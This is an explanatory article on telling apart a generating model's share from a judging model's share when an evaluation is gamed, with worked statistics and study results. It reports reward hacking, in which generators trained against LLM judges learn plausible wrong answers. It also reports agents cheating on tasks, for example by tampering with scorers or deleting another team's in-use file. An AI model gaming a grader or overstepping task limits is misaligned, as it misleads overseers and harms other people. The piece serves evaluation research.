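# Separating the generator's share from the judge's share when an evaluation is gamed

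## Two models, one score: what the question is

AI developers often use one model to score the answers, arguments or code that another model writes. This costs little, and it covers tasks for which nobody has written an automatic check. Developers use the scores to train models, choose among draft answers and compare products.

A wrong answer may get a high score because the model that wrote it is good at sounding right, because the grading model is easy to fool, or because the two are badly matched. Each cause needs a different fix, and the score alone does not show which one is responsible. Experiments that try to separate the causes come from research on reward hacking (models that learn to collect a score without doing the task), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) and debate (models that argue a case before a judge).

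### One wrong sum

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer that passed. Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter; the task is to find the total. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A model with 7 billion parameters received the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say yes or no to whether the final answer was right. The solution scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to pass.

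The model that produces the answer is the *generator*, also called the policy during training. The model that scores the answer is the *judge*, also called the evaluator or verifier, though a classifier or a person can fill the same role. Showing that 31 is wrong requires a *gold label*, an independent check that neither the judge nor the training process has access to. Wang's problems come from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school maths problems with known answers, so a short program can supply the gold label by comparing final numbers. An *exploit* is an output that the judge accepts but the gold label marks as wrong. The term does not imply intent, so the 31 counts as an exploit even though it looks like a slip in addition.

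Two rates describe how a judge treats a generator's answers. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. (Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, report the true-negative rate instead, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Wang set the pass mark so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training against it began, and then left the mark where it was. For the pair of models above, that gives these counts per 1,000 answers of each kind:

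| Answers from the 1.5-billion generator | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 correct, before training | 800 | 200 |
| 1,000 wrong, before training | 218 | 782 |
| 1,000 wrong, training steps 101–150 | 540 | 460 |

In all three rows, Wang used the same *frozen judge*, meaning that its weights and prompt stayed fixed while the generator changed. The false-positive rate still more than doubled, so it describes a judge facing one particular generator's mistakes. The 540 is probably somewhat too high, because the gold label has errors. Wang checked 300 answers that judges had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that the program had misread 17 of them, including 12 from this pair.

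A stricter pass mark also lowers both rates. *Judge AUC* doesn't depend on the pass mark. It is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC still varies slightly with the generator. Before training, Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.873 on answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and 0.885 on answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

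### Searching for a yes

An occasional slip like the 31 would matter less if developers drew one answer and stopped. In practice they search.

The simplest search is *best-of-n selection*: the generator writes n answers to the same problem and the developer keeps the one with the highest judge score. Zhou and colleagues studied a close relative, in which they drew 64 answers per problem and kept every one that the verifier accepted. This helps when some of the answers are correct and the judge is decent. When the generator cannot solve the problem at all, the same procedure picks out the mistakes that look best. At a false-positive rate of 0.218, eight wrong answers have an 86% chance of including at least one that passes, if the judge's errors are independent. (They are unlikely to be quite independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes.)

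*Reinforcement learning* goes further, because it changes the generator itself. In each of Wang's training steps, the generator wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and the judge scored them. The training method then compared each answer's score with the average for its group of eight and adjusted the generator's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. The next step used the adjusted generator. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), where the judge was also the only source of reward, each step used 32 prompts with 8 answers apiece, so the judge scored 76,800 answers in a run of 300 steps. A trick that the generator produces once in ten thousand answers would appear about eight times in such a run, even if training did nothing to encourage it.

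Neither procedure uses the gold label, so both treat an exploit the same as a correct answer with the same score. In Wang's pair, the judge's acceptance rate on 200 unseen problems rose from 0.66 to 0.78 over 150 steps, but accuracy started and ended at 0.61. The generator could have learned from the same recipe, since accuracy rose by about five points when Wang used the gold label as the reward.

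OpenAI describes a related shift on its alignment blog. During reinforcement learning, a model became more sensitive mainly to what it believed the grader preferred. The change was small and flatter in comparisons that left out the grader.

### Who plays which part

Reward hacking research uses the roles described above. A policy trains on a judge's score, and researchers compare that score with a gold label kept out of training. For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, the judge is often a program rather than a language model. The program runs tests on the finished work, and the agent may get its score by tampering with the program.

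Jailbreak studies involve three roles. An attacker, either a person or a model, writes messages meant to get a target model to help with something it should refuse. A separate scoring judge then reads the target's reply and labels the attempt a success or a failure. "Evaluator" could mean either the target, which the attacker has to get past, or the scoring judge, which decides whether the attempt counts. If the target's reply sounds compliant but contains nothing useful, the scoring judge may label the attempt a success even though the target didn't help. Anyone dividing the blame for a high success rate therefore has to specify which model they mean by "evaluator".

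Debate began as a proposal for supervising models on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer alone. One or two debaters argue for an answer, and a judge, often a person or a weaker model, decides what is right. With a single debater this is persuasion, and an exploit is a wrong answer that the debater persuades the judge to accept. With two debaters, each can attack the other's errors, but the outcome now depends on two generators. The verdict can then be wrong even if the judge weighed the speeches sensibly, because the honest side argued badly.

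### Why one number does not identify the cause

Suppose a developer learns what share of the answers that passed a judge are wrong. Write *p* for the generator's accuracy, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Out of all answers, a fraction *pt* is correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. The share of exploits among accepted answers is therefore

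(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In Wang's figures, the generator with the higher share of exploits was the less persuasive one. Early in training under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger generator was right in about 50% of its sampled answers and the smaller one in about 23%. With the rates from before training, the formula gives roughly 21% exploits among the larger generator's accepted answers and 40% among the smaller one's. But the judge accepted the smaller generator's mistakes less often, with a false-positive rate of 0.161 against 0.218. The smaller generator's share of exploits is higher because it makes so many more mistakes for the judge to catch.

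Public rankings have a different version of the problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating here covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, the task was to make room in a build cache shared between teams, and the agent removed another team's file of 9,100 MB while it was still in use. The margins of error are wide enough that neighbouring places in the table mean little (Claude Opus 5.5, at 4.1%,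 has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but they are far too narrow to explain the 62-point gap between the lowest and highest rates.

Generators clearly differ, then, under these tests. But every model faced the same tests, and so the ranking offers no estimate of how much a better grader would change. Take two imaginary models that cheat in 1% and 60% of runs, and suppose engineers close the loopholes in the scoring. The worse model might fall to 5%, because it had been using the same few holes over and over. Or it might stay at 55%, because it finds new ones. Today's ranking is compatible with both. (Gray Swan's jailbreak tests rank models too, but as targets. In its contest of November 2026, human attackers broke the hardest of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts and the easiest in 11.4%.)

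Changing which model labels the cheating does little to separate the generator's share from the judge's. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on public test data but fails on hidden data. Two language models labelled the runs with access to the hidden-data results. By their labels, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, in 76.1% of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. A third labeller, from a model family not represented among the agents, put the overall rate at 59.5%, compared with 57.1% for the original two. This is good evidence that the labels don't reflect one model's quirks. It doesn't show what effect a better grader would have, because the agents gamed the public test score, which stayed the same.

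The choice of labeller matters when cases are unclear. On a task that contained nothing to learn, one of the two original labellers found cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. The UK AI Security Institute used a single automated monitor to label cheating in its own evaluations. It tested the monitor against examples that people had identified, but treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

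### Generator, judge or pair

If the generator is the cause, its wrong answers would get past most judges, so replacing the judge would help little. The repair is to change the generator's training or instructions, or to use a different model. Prasad and colleagues tried the simplest version, a rule in the prompt that warned agents against leakage and similar shortcuts. It lowered the average cheating rate by about 6 percentage points, to 54%. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's cheating rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.

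If the judge is the cause, most generators will exploit the same weakness, so retraining one of them solves the problem only until the next one arrives. Effort should then go into improving the judge by using a larger model, giving it a reference answer, or using test data that the generator cannot reach. A judge that could run the addition would have caught the 31 regardless of which generator wrote it.

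The remaining possibility is that neither model is unusual and the failure comes from their combination. Statisticians call this an interaction, and pairing every generator with every judge makes it possible to estimate its share of the total variation. In an older example, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play both parts. One copy rewrote college application essays, and another scored each draft and suggested changes, for five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, whose ratings dropped in the last round. A third copy, which read each essay without the preceding conversation, gave scores close to the human raters' on the same essays. This suggests that neither the essays alone nor GPT-3.5's ability as a judge explains the gap.

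Pan and colleagues suspected that the history shared by author and judge could lead both copies to misread the scoring guide in the same way, so they varied how many earlier drafts each side could see. When the two sides saw different numbers of drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. With only 23 essays in each condition, this does not prove that the gap had disappeared, and GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect to begin with. Still, they changed only how many drafts each side saw, without improving either model. A developer who had blamed either model would have had little reason to try this.

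## Changing one side at a time

The simplest way to find out which model is responsible is to replace one and keep the other fixed. If a frozen judge scores old answers and then new ones, any change in how many it accepts comes from the generator's answers. If two judges score the same answers, any difference comes from the judges. The questions, the pass mark and the gold label have to stay the same throughout.

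A judge's instructions count as part of the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and used several judges to pick the best program for each problem. (This is not the Zhou of *Variation in Verification*.) Under strict instructions, the share of its picks that Llama-3.1-8B marked as passing was 0.11 below the share that passed the hidden tests. Under lenient instructions, with the same programs and the same judge weights, it was 0.72 above.

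### What a pass rate is made of

Let *r* be the pass rate, the share of all answers that the judge accepts. With *p*, *t* and *f* again standing for the generator's accuracy, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate,

*r* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overstates the generator:

*r* − *p* = (1 − *p*)*f* − *p*(1 − *t*).

The term 1 − *t* is the *false-negative rate*, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The overstatement is therefore the wrong answers the judge accepts minus the correct answers it rejects.

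The overstatement can never exceed 1 − *p*, because *f* is at most 1 and the second term only lowers the total. A judge can overstate the accuracy of a generator that is right 20% of the time by up to 0.80, but that of one that is right 90% of the time by only 0.10. This ceiling follows from the definitions, so no experiment could exceed it. Zhou's version of the ceiling uses the accuracy from before training, so it could fail if training made the generator less accurate. With either version, the interesting measurement is how close a real generator and judge come to the ceiling.

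A poor judge can produce only a small overstatement if the generator gives few wrong answers. When Zhou let a 4-billion-parameter model reason step by step, it got 84% of a set of maths problems right. After training against its own verdicts, it accepted 54% of its wrong answers, but the overstatement was only 0.086.

Solving the first equation for *p* gives an estimate of accuracy from the pass rate: *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. The correction works only with values of *t* and *f* that hold for the generator under test.

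### Error rates belong to pairs

A judge's false-positive rate depends on whose mistakes it sees, so a rate measured on one generator may not hold for another.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two generators on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. On the engineering questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 36% of the wrong answers from Gemma 3 12B and 20% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of that difference may arise because the two generators failed on different questions. Applying a judge's error rates on one generator's answers to another generator can reverse their ranking, as happened on the biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but when Fiedler applied Mistral's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49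 points behind, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant. The error came mainly from the difference in true-positive rates, since Mistral accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma's.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test that kept the questions fixed. The researchers took 200 questions, each with a correct answer and a flawed one by GPT-4o, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers using the same prompts and error types. Seven judges had to pick the better answer in each pair. All seven did worse on Claude's set, by 17.8 points on average, although an automated check had rated the two sets about equally subtle.

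The ranking of the judges hardly moved for most types of error, but their scores fell by very different amounts. On a measure that required the right choice with the two answers in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.5 points and Llama-3.3-70B lost 34.2. A stable ranking is therefore not enough to show that the change was on the generator's side alone, because a substantial interaction between generator and judge can leave the ranking the same.

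### Self-play with the reasoning switched off

Zhou's main experiment applies both kinds of replacement to the same exploits, using Alibaba's Qwen3 models and the GSM8K maths problems. In *self-play*, one model is both generator and judge. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them without seeing a reference answer. Zhou then paired an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same question and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The experiment used two rounds and three random seeds.

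To leave plenty of room for accuracy to rise, Zhou also switched off the model's step-by-step thinking and had it return only a final answer and a trace of its working. This held the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy near 20% on problems it could solve 93% of the time when it could think step by step.

Over the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The pass rate ended 0.735 above accuracy, close to the ceiling of 0.791. Most of this overstatement was there at the start, because the untrained model already accepted 65% of its own wrong answers. The initial gap was 0.51, and training added about 0.23. The original judge is therefore the first place to look for why the score is so wrong, but explaining why it rose requires comparing the answers.

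The Rogan–Gladen correction would not have exposed the problem, because with the error rates from before training it turns a pass rate of 0.938 into an estimated accuracy of about 0.92.

In self-play, the same model is both generator and judge, so training changes both at once. Zhou therefore froze the original judge and gave it wrong answers that the generator produced before and after training, on a subset of 128 questions. The frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The number of wrong answers barely changed. The post-training wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with incorrect arithmetic, so padding does not explain why it accepted them.

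That comparison shows that the answers changed, and a further control shows why. Zhou repeated the training with the same method and data but used exact match to the correct answer as the reward. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the overstatement moved by less than 0.01. When the judge's verdict was the reward, the pass rate had risen by 0.14 in the same comparison while accuracy stayed flat. The generator therefore changed because of what the judge rewarded. A developer who saw only the frozen-judge result might retrain the generator against the same judge and get the same exploits again.

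A before-and-after comparison also describes only the generator from one training run, which may not be typical of the recipe. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge and ran the recipe with five seeds, the judge's pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Splitting a two-by-two table

Zhou next kept the answers fixed and had other judges score them. The figures below are false-positive rates on the 4-billion model's wrong answers, from the seed that Zhou describes as the most conservative.

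| Judge | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 0.438 | 0.552 |

The Qwen3-4B and Llama rows are enough to show how a split works. Zhou reports these four rates, but not the arithmetic that follows. It treats Qwen3-4B as one fixed judge, which seems reasonable because the rise was nearly the same in the frozen-judge check.

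The new answers raise the false-positive rate by 0.255 under Qwen and by 0.088 under Llama, an average of 0.1715. That average is the generator's effect. Qwen accepts more than Llama by 0.171 on the old answers and by 0.338 on the new ones, an average of 0.2545, which is the judge's effect. If the two sides simply added up, the rise would be the same under both judges. It is 0.167 larger under Qwen, and that difference is the interaction. (Statisticians usually measure from the average of all four cells. The main effects are then plus or minus 0.086 for the answers and 0.127 for the judges, with 0.042 left over in each cell.)

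Rates near 1 cannot rise much, so a probability scale can create or hide an interaction. The usual alternative is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *f*/(1 − *f*), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1.

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| New answers instead of old | 0.1715 | 1.00 |
| Qwen instead of Llama | 0.2545 | 1.35 |
| Extra rise under Qwen (interaction) | 0.167 | 1.29 |

Here the interaction remains when the effects are measured in log-odds instead of probabilities, and it grows relative to the generator's effect. When Gemma replaces Llama, the interaction shrinks from about half of the generator's effect on the probability scale to just over a quarter in log-odds. Gemma was already accepting 76% of wrong answers before training, so part of the apparent difference between Gemma and Qwen arose because Gemma's acceptance rate had limited room to rise.

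The Llama interaction is probably smaller in a typical run. Averaged over three seeds, the panel in the table's last row accepted 65% of the new wrong answers. The panel accepts an answer only if every member does, including Llama, so Llama alone must have accepted at least 65% on average. Since the panel's starting rate was nearly identical, the average rise under Llama was probably at least 0.17, roughly twice the figure in the table.

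### Which side goes first

Suppose a team starts with Llama judging the old answers and ends with Qwen judging the new ones. The false-positive rate rises by 0.426, from 0.480 to 0.906. The share of that rise attributed to the generator depends on whether the team replaces the generator or the judge first.

| Order of replacement | Credited to the answers | Credited to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, then judge | 0.088 | 0.338 |
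| Judge, then answers | 0.255 | 0.171 |
| Average of the two | 0.1715 | 0.2545 |

Both orders account for the whole rise, but the share attributed to the answers is 21% in one and 60% in the other, because the share for whichever replacement comes second also includes the interaction.

Other fields have the same problem. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, give the example of a credit score that changes either because the customer has grown richer or because the bank has a new scoring model. They average each side's contribution over the two orders of change. This is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The two parts always add up to the total change, and a side that did not change gets none of it. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*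 (2026) uses the same rule for bank forecasts, where many inputs may change between two runs and their contributions, though exact for any order of replacement, differ from one order to another.

With only one generator and one judge to replace, the rule needs four cells: the old answers under the old judge, the new answers under the old judge, the old answers under the new judge, and the new answers under the new judge. In this two-by-two table, the rule gives the same numbers as the main effects. A team that deletes its old answers or loses access to the old judge can no longer apply the rule.

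The rule splits the interaction equally by convention. The individual cells are more useful than the averages to a team deciding what to do next. If the new answers are already in use, swapping Qwen for Llama lowers the false-positive rate by 0.338, well above the judge's average contribution of 0.2545.

Changing both sides together can also hide a generator that has become better at passing wrong answers. Suppose the team trains the generator and, in the same week, replaces Qwen with Llama as the judge. The false-positive rate falls from 0.651 to 0.568, which looks like progress. Averaged over both orders, the change of judge lowers the rate by 0.2545, while the change in answers raises it by 0.1715. The overall rate falls only because the new judge is stricter.

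### When every judge accepts the same mistake

Zhou's exploits transfer, meaning that training against one judge also made the answers more acceptable to judges not used in training. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three model families newly accepted after training, 117 had no acceptances before it. In a grid, a rise that appears under every judge counts as the generator's effect, so the natural conclusion is that the generator has become more persuasive.

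The same numbers would appear if all the judges shared a weakness and the generator had found it. No calculation on the grid can separate these explanations, because the judges don't differ in whether they have the weakness. Telling the explanations apart requires adding a judge without it.

Two studies give reason to expect shared weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two different kinds of judge. It lists several possible causes, including shared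 training, literal reading of the scoring guide and disagreement among the human raters, but its data are not enough to distinguish between them. Disagreement among raters would mean that some of the error comes from the gold labels, which is unlikely on GSM8K, where the right answer is a number.

Exploits don't always transfer from one judge to another. Wang found that exploits trained against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those trained against stronger judges partly fooled it.

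Developers often re-score with a judge from another company to check that a gain is real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a gain of 0.069 under the original judges and 0.129 under Claude Opus 4.8, and concludes that the improvement does not depend on the judges' shared provider. That conclusion is fair, but it does not establish that the answers improved. Zhou's exploits would have passed the same check. With the rates for Llama and Gemma, the identity gives pass rates that rise from about 0.54 to 0.58 for Llama and from about 0.81 to 0.93 for Gemma, with no gain in accuracy. The prompt study's 48 hand-labelled examples are better evidence, since the outside judge agreed with a person on 80% of decisions about factual support.

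### Why a panel may not help

If one judge has a blind spot, several judges together might cover it. Zhou argues that they can't when they all respond to the same signal. Let *s* be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let *q*ᵢ(*s*) be the chance that judge *i* accepts it. The argument assumes that more plausible answers never have a lower chance of acceptance, and that the judges decide independently once *s* is fixed. For a panel that accepts only when every judge does,

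panel's false-positive rate = average of [*q*₁(*s*) × *q*₂(*s*) × …] ≥ *f*₁ × *f*₂ × …

where the average runs over all wrong answers and *f*ᵢ is each judge's own false-positive rate. A made-up case shows why. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and each of three judges accepts 90% of them, while the other half look odd and each judge accepts 10%. Every judge has a false-positive rate of 0.5. Fully independent judges would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three all accept 36.5%, because they make their mistakes on the same half.

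The result also holds for majority votes and for any other rule under which an extra acceptance never turns a pass into a fail. If training makes wrong answers so plausible that every judge almost always accepts them, the panel almost always accepts them too.

In Zhou's data, the panel of judges from three families accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Independent judges with the same individual rates would have accepted 47%, and Llama alone accepted 57%. On the smaller test set, training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

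The argument's weak point is its assumption of a single signal. The judges' acceptances correlate at 0.29 to 0.38, which fits a shared sense of plausibility, but the correlation may also arise because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, allowed for difficulty and still found that nine judges from seven families carried about as much information as two independent ones. The inequality compares a panel only with an independent one, so it does not show that panels are useless. A panel that must be unanimous to accept an answer will reliably reject plausible mistakes if even one member does, so the practical question is how to get such a judge.

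### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told a Qwen3-4B judge to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the same model to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted an acceptance only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted in a test of 128 questions. The judge could see the generator's solution in both conditions. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved in the same way, to a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

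On the full test set, Zhou also hid the generator's solution until the judge had solved the problem. This judge's false-positive rate was 0.012 on the old answers and 0.010 on the new ones, and it still accepted 97% of correct answers. The new answers had raised acceptance by 0.255 under the ordinary Qwen judge, but they had no visible effect on this one. In this case, at least, the generator's apparent skill came from a weakness that the other judges shared.

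A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. That limit was 0.07 for Qwen3-4B. The recomputing judge's rate of 0.719 is about ten times higher, so it could not have reached its verdicts by solving the problems independently. Either the solution it was shown influenced its work, or it did not recompute.

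When Zhou used the blind solver's verdict as the training reward, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds. The model's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the change prevented the exploits without teaching it any maths.

The method needs a judge that can do the task. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement for its picks from 0.378 to 0.227. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of that judge's own programs were wrong. Zhou's main experiment is a favourable case because the generator had its reasoning switched off while the judge could solve nearly every problem. In the Gemma replication, the blind solver also had reasoning enabled and up to 2,048 tokens, against 256 for the ordinary judge, so extra thinking may account for some of its advantage.

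Accidental agreement is also unlikely on GSM8K, since a wrong answer can be almost any number. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models on multiple-choice questions, which in effect tested a blind solver. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because the judge and the weaker model had often picked the same wrong option.

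## How a crossed grid splits the variance

A *crossed grid* pairs every generator with every judge, one pair per cell. With several models on each side, a researcher can estimate how much of the variation in outcomes is associated with the generator, how much with the judge and how much with particular pairs. Replacing one model at a time, or using a two-by-two table, describes only the few models involved.

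### The two-way model

Let *y*ᵢⱼₖ be result number *k* from the pairing of generator *i* with judge *j*. The usual model for a crossed grid is

*y*ᵢⱼₖ = *μ* + *g*ᵢ + *h*ⱼ + *m*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼₖ

Here *μ* is the overall mean. The generator's *main effect*, *g*ᵢ, is how far it raises or lowers the outcome on average over all the judges, and *h*ⱼ is the judge's main effect, averaged over all the generators. The *interaction*, *m*ᵢⱼ, is what remains of a cell's average after subtracting the overall mean and both main effects. The *residual*, *e*ᵢⱼₖ, is the difference between a single result and its cell's average.

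An invented example shows the arithmetic. Three generators face three judges, and each entry is the percentage of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

| | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 15 | 39 | 39 | 31 |
| Generator B | 21 | 45 | 45 | 37 |
| Generator C | 30 | 54 | 72 | 52 |
| Average | 22 | 46 | 52 | 40 |

Generator C averages 52 against an overall mean of 40, so its main effect is +12. Judge Z's main effect is also +12. If the two effects just added up, C's wrong answers would pass Z at a rate of 40 + 12 + 12 = 64. The actual rate is 72, which leaves an interaction of +8. The same subtraction gives −4 for each of the other cells in C's row and Z's column, and +2 for each of the remaining four.

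The *sum of squares* for a source is the total of its squared effects over all the cells:

- Generators: 3 × (9² + 3² + 12²) = 702
- Judges: 3 × (18² + 6² + 12²) = 1,512
- Interaction: 8² + 4 × 4² + 4 × 2² = 144

These sums of squares add up to 2,358, the same total you get by squaring each cell's distance from 40 and adding the nine results. The *variance share* of a source, written η² (eta squared), is its sum of squares divided by the total. Generators account for 29.8%, judges for 64.1% and the interaction for 6.1%. The sums of squares add up to the total because every cell holds the same number of results. In an unbalanced grid they overlap, and the researcher has to choose a rule for dividing the overlap.

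Judges Y and Z treat generators A and B identically but differ by 18 points on C, even though the interaction share is only 6%. A developer who runs C under Z could therefore lower the false-positive rate by 18 points by switching to Y. The main effects also make Z look 6 points more lenient than Y across all generators, when it is more lenient only on C. This happens because one unusually high cell raises the averages of its row and column, so the main effects include part of the effect specific to that pair.

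### Why each cell needs repeats

The 18-point difference might be luck. To check, suppose each figure in the table averages two batches of answers, and in every cell one batch scored 3 points above the average and the other 3 points below. The residual sum of squares is then 9 × 2 × 3² = 162. The other sums of squares double because each cell now counts twice, so the interaction's becomes 288.

To compare the sums fairly, we divide each by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent quantities that went into it. The interaction has (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 and the residual has 9, one per cell. This gives *mean squares* of 72 for the interaction and 18 for the residual. Noise alone would make them about equal, so a ratio of 4 is fair evidence of a real interaction (*p* ≈ 0.04). We estimate the interaction variance by subtracting the residual mean square and dividing by the number of batches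 per cell, which gives (72 − 18)/2 = 27.

Suppose instead that the two batches fell 6 points above and below their cell's average. The nine averages are the same as before, but the residual mean square rises to 72, equal to the interaction's, so the evidence for a special pair is gone. The interaction's share of the variance falls only from 5.9% to 5.4%. With one batch per cell, there would be no residual to compare the interaction against. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the same problem with models answering test questions. If a model attempts each question only once, nobody can tell its particular strength on a question from a lucky guess.

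The repeats have to redo every step that could have come out differently. In a grid where each cell is a training run, that means new runs with new random seeds, because more answers from one trained model only make the estimate for that run more precise. Each repeat also has to be a new response, not a stored copy. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had judges score every answer three times, but the service that relayed the requests was storing and reusing replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeat cells contained an exact copy of an earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand caught the fault because the copies had the same response identifiers.

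### Six generators and six judges

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ran a grid large enough for this analysis in *EvalDetectBench*, which measures whether models can recognise that they are being tested. (This is not the Li of *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*.) Six models supplied transcripts of ordinary use, drawn from a public collection of coding-agent sessions. The same six models judged them, with about 50 transcripts in each cell. Each judge answered two yes-or-no questions about a transcript, and the outcome was the average of the two answers.

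That outcome is the judge's belief that a transcript comes from a test. It is not an exploit, because no judge was deciding whether an answer was correct. The shares therefore don't directly measure which side is responsible when a wrong answer passes, but a study of exploits would need the same design.

| Source | Share of all variation | Share with the residual left out |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 11.25% | 27.1% |
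| Judge | 27.08% | 65.2% |
| Interaction | 3.21% | 7.7% |
| Residual | 58.47% | – |

All the transcripts came from real use, so ideally the generator's share would be zero. But every judge found the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more test-like, Claude transcripts averaged 0.410, GPT transcripts 0.527 and Gemini transcripts 0.603. The differences between judges were even larger than those between generators, since some judges were more ready than others to call any transcript a test.

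Li and colleagues report no significance test for the interaction, but their other figures allow a rough one. They imply about 1,750 residual degrees of freedom, which makes the interaction's mean square nearly four times the residual's. So the interaction is probably real, though small. This calculation treats all the results as independent, so it overstates the evidence for the interaction if the six judges read the same transcripts.

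The table's last column divides each source's share by the 41.54% that the generator, judge and interaction account for together. The judge's share is still 2.4 times the generator's, but it rises from about a quarter to about two thirds. A researcher who analysed only the 36 cell averages would get roughly these larger shares without deliberately leaving anything out. The smaller shares describe variation between single transcripts, including differences in what the users had asked for, while the larger shares describe variation between averages.

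With yes-or-no verdicts the contrast can be extreme. Take the invented grid again, but record each wrong answer as 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Even when a cell's acceptance rate *P* is known exactly, single verdicts in it vary by *P*(1 − *P*). The shares become:

| Source | Cell averages | Single verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| Judge | 64.1% | 7.0% |
| Interaction | 6.1% | 0.7% |
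| Residual | – | 89.1% |

The models are the same in both columns. The judge can account for 64% or 7% of the variation in the same grid, depending on the unit, so shares from two studies are comparable only if both used the same unit.

### Beyond the models in the grid

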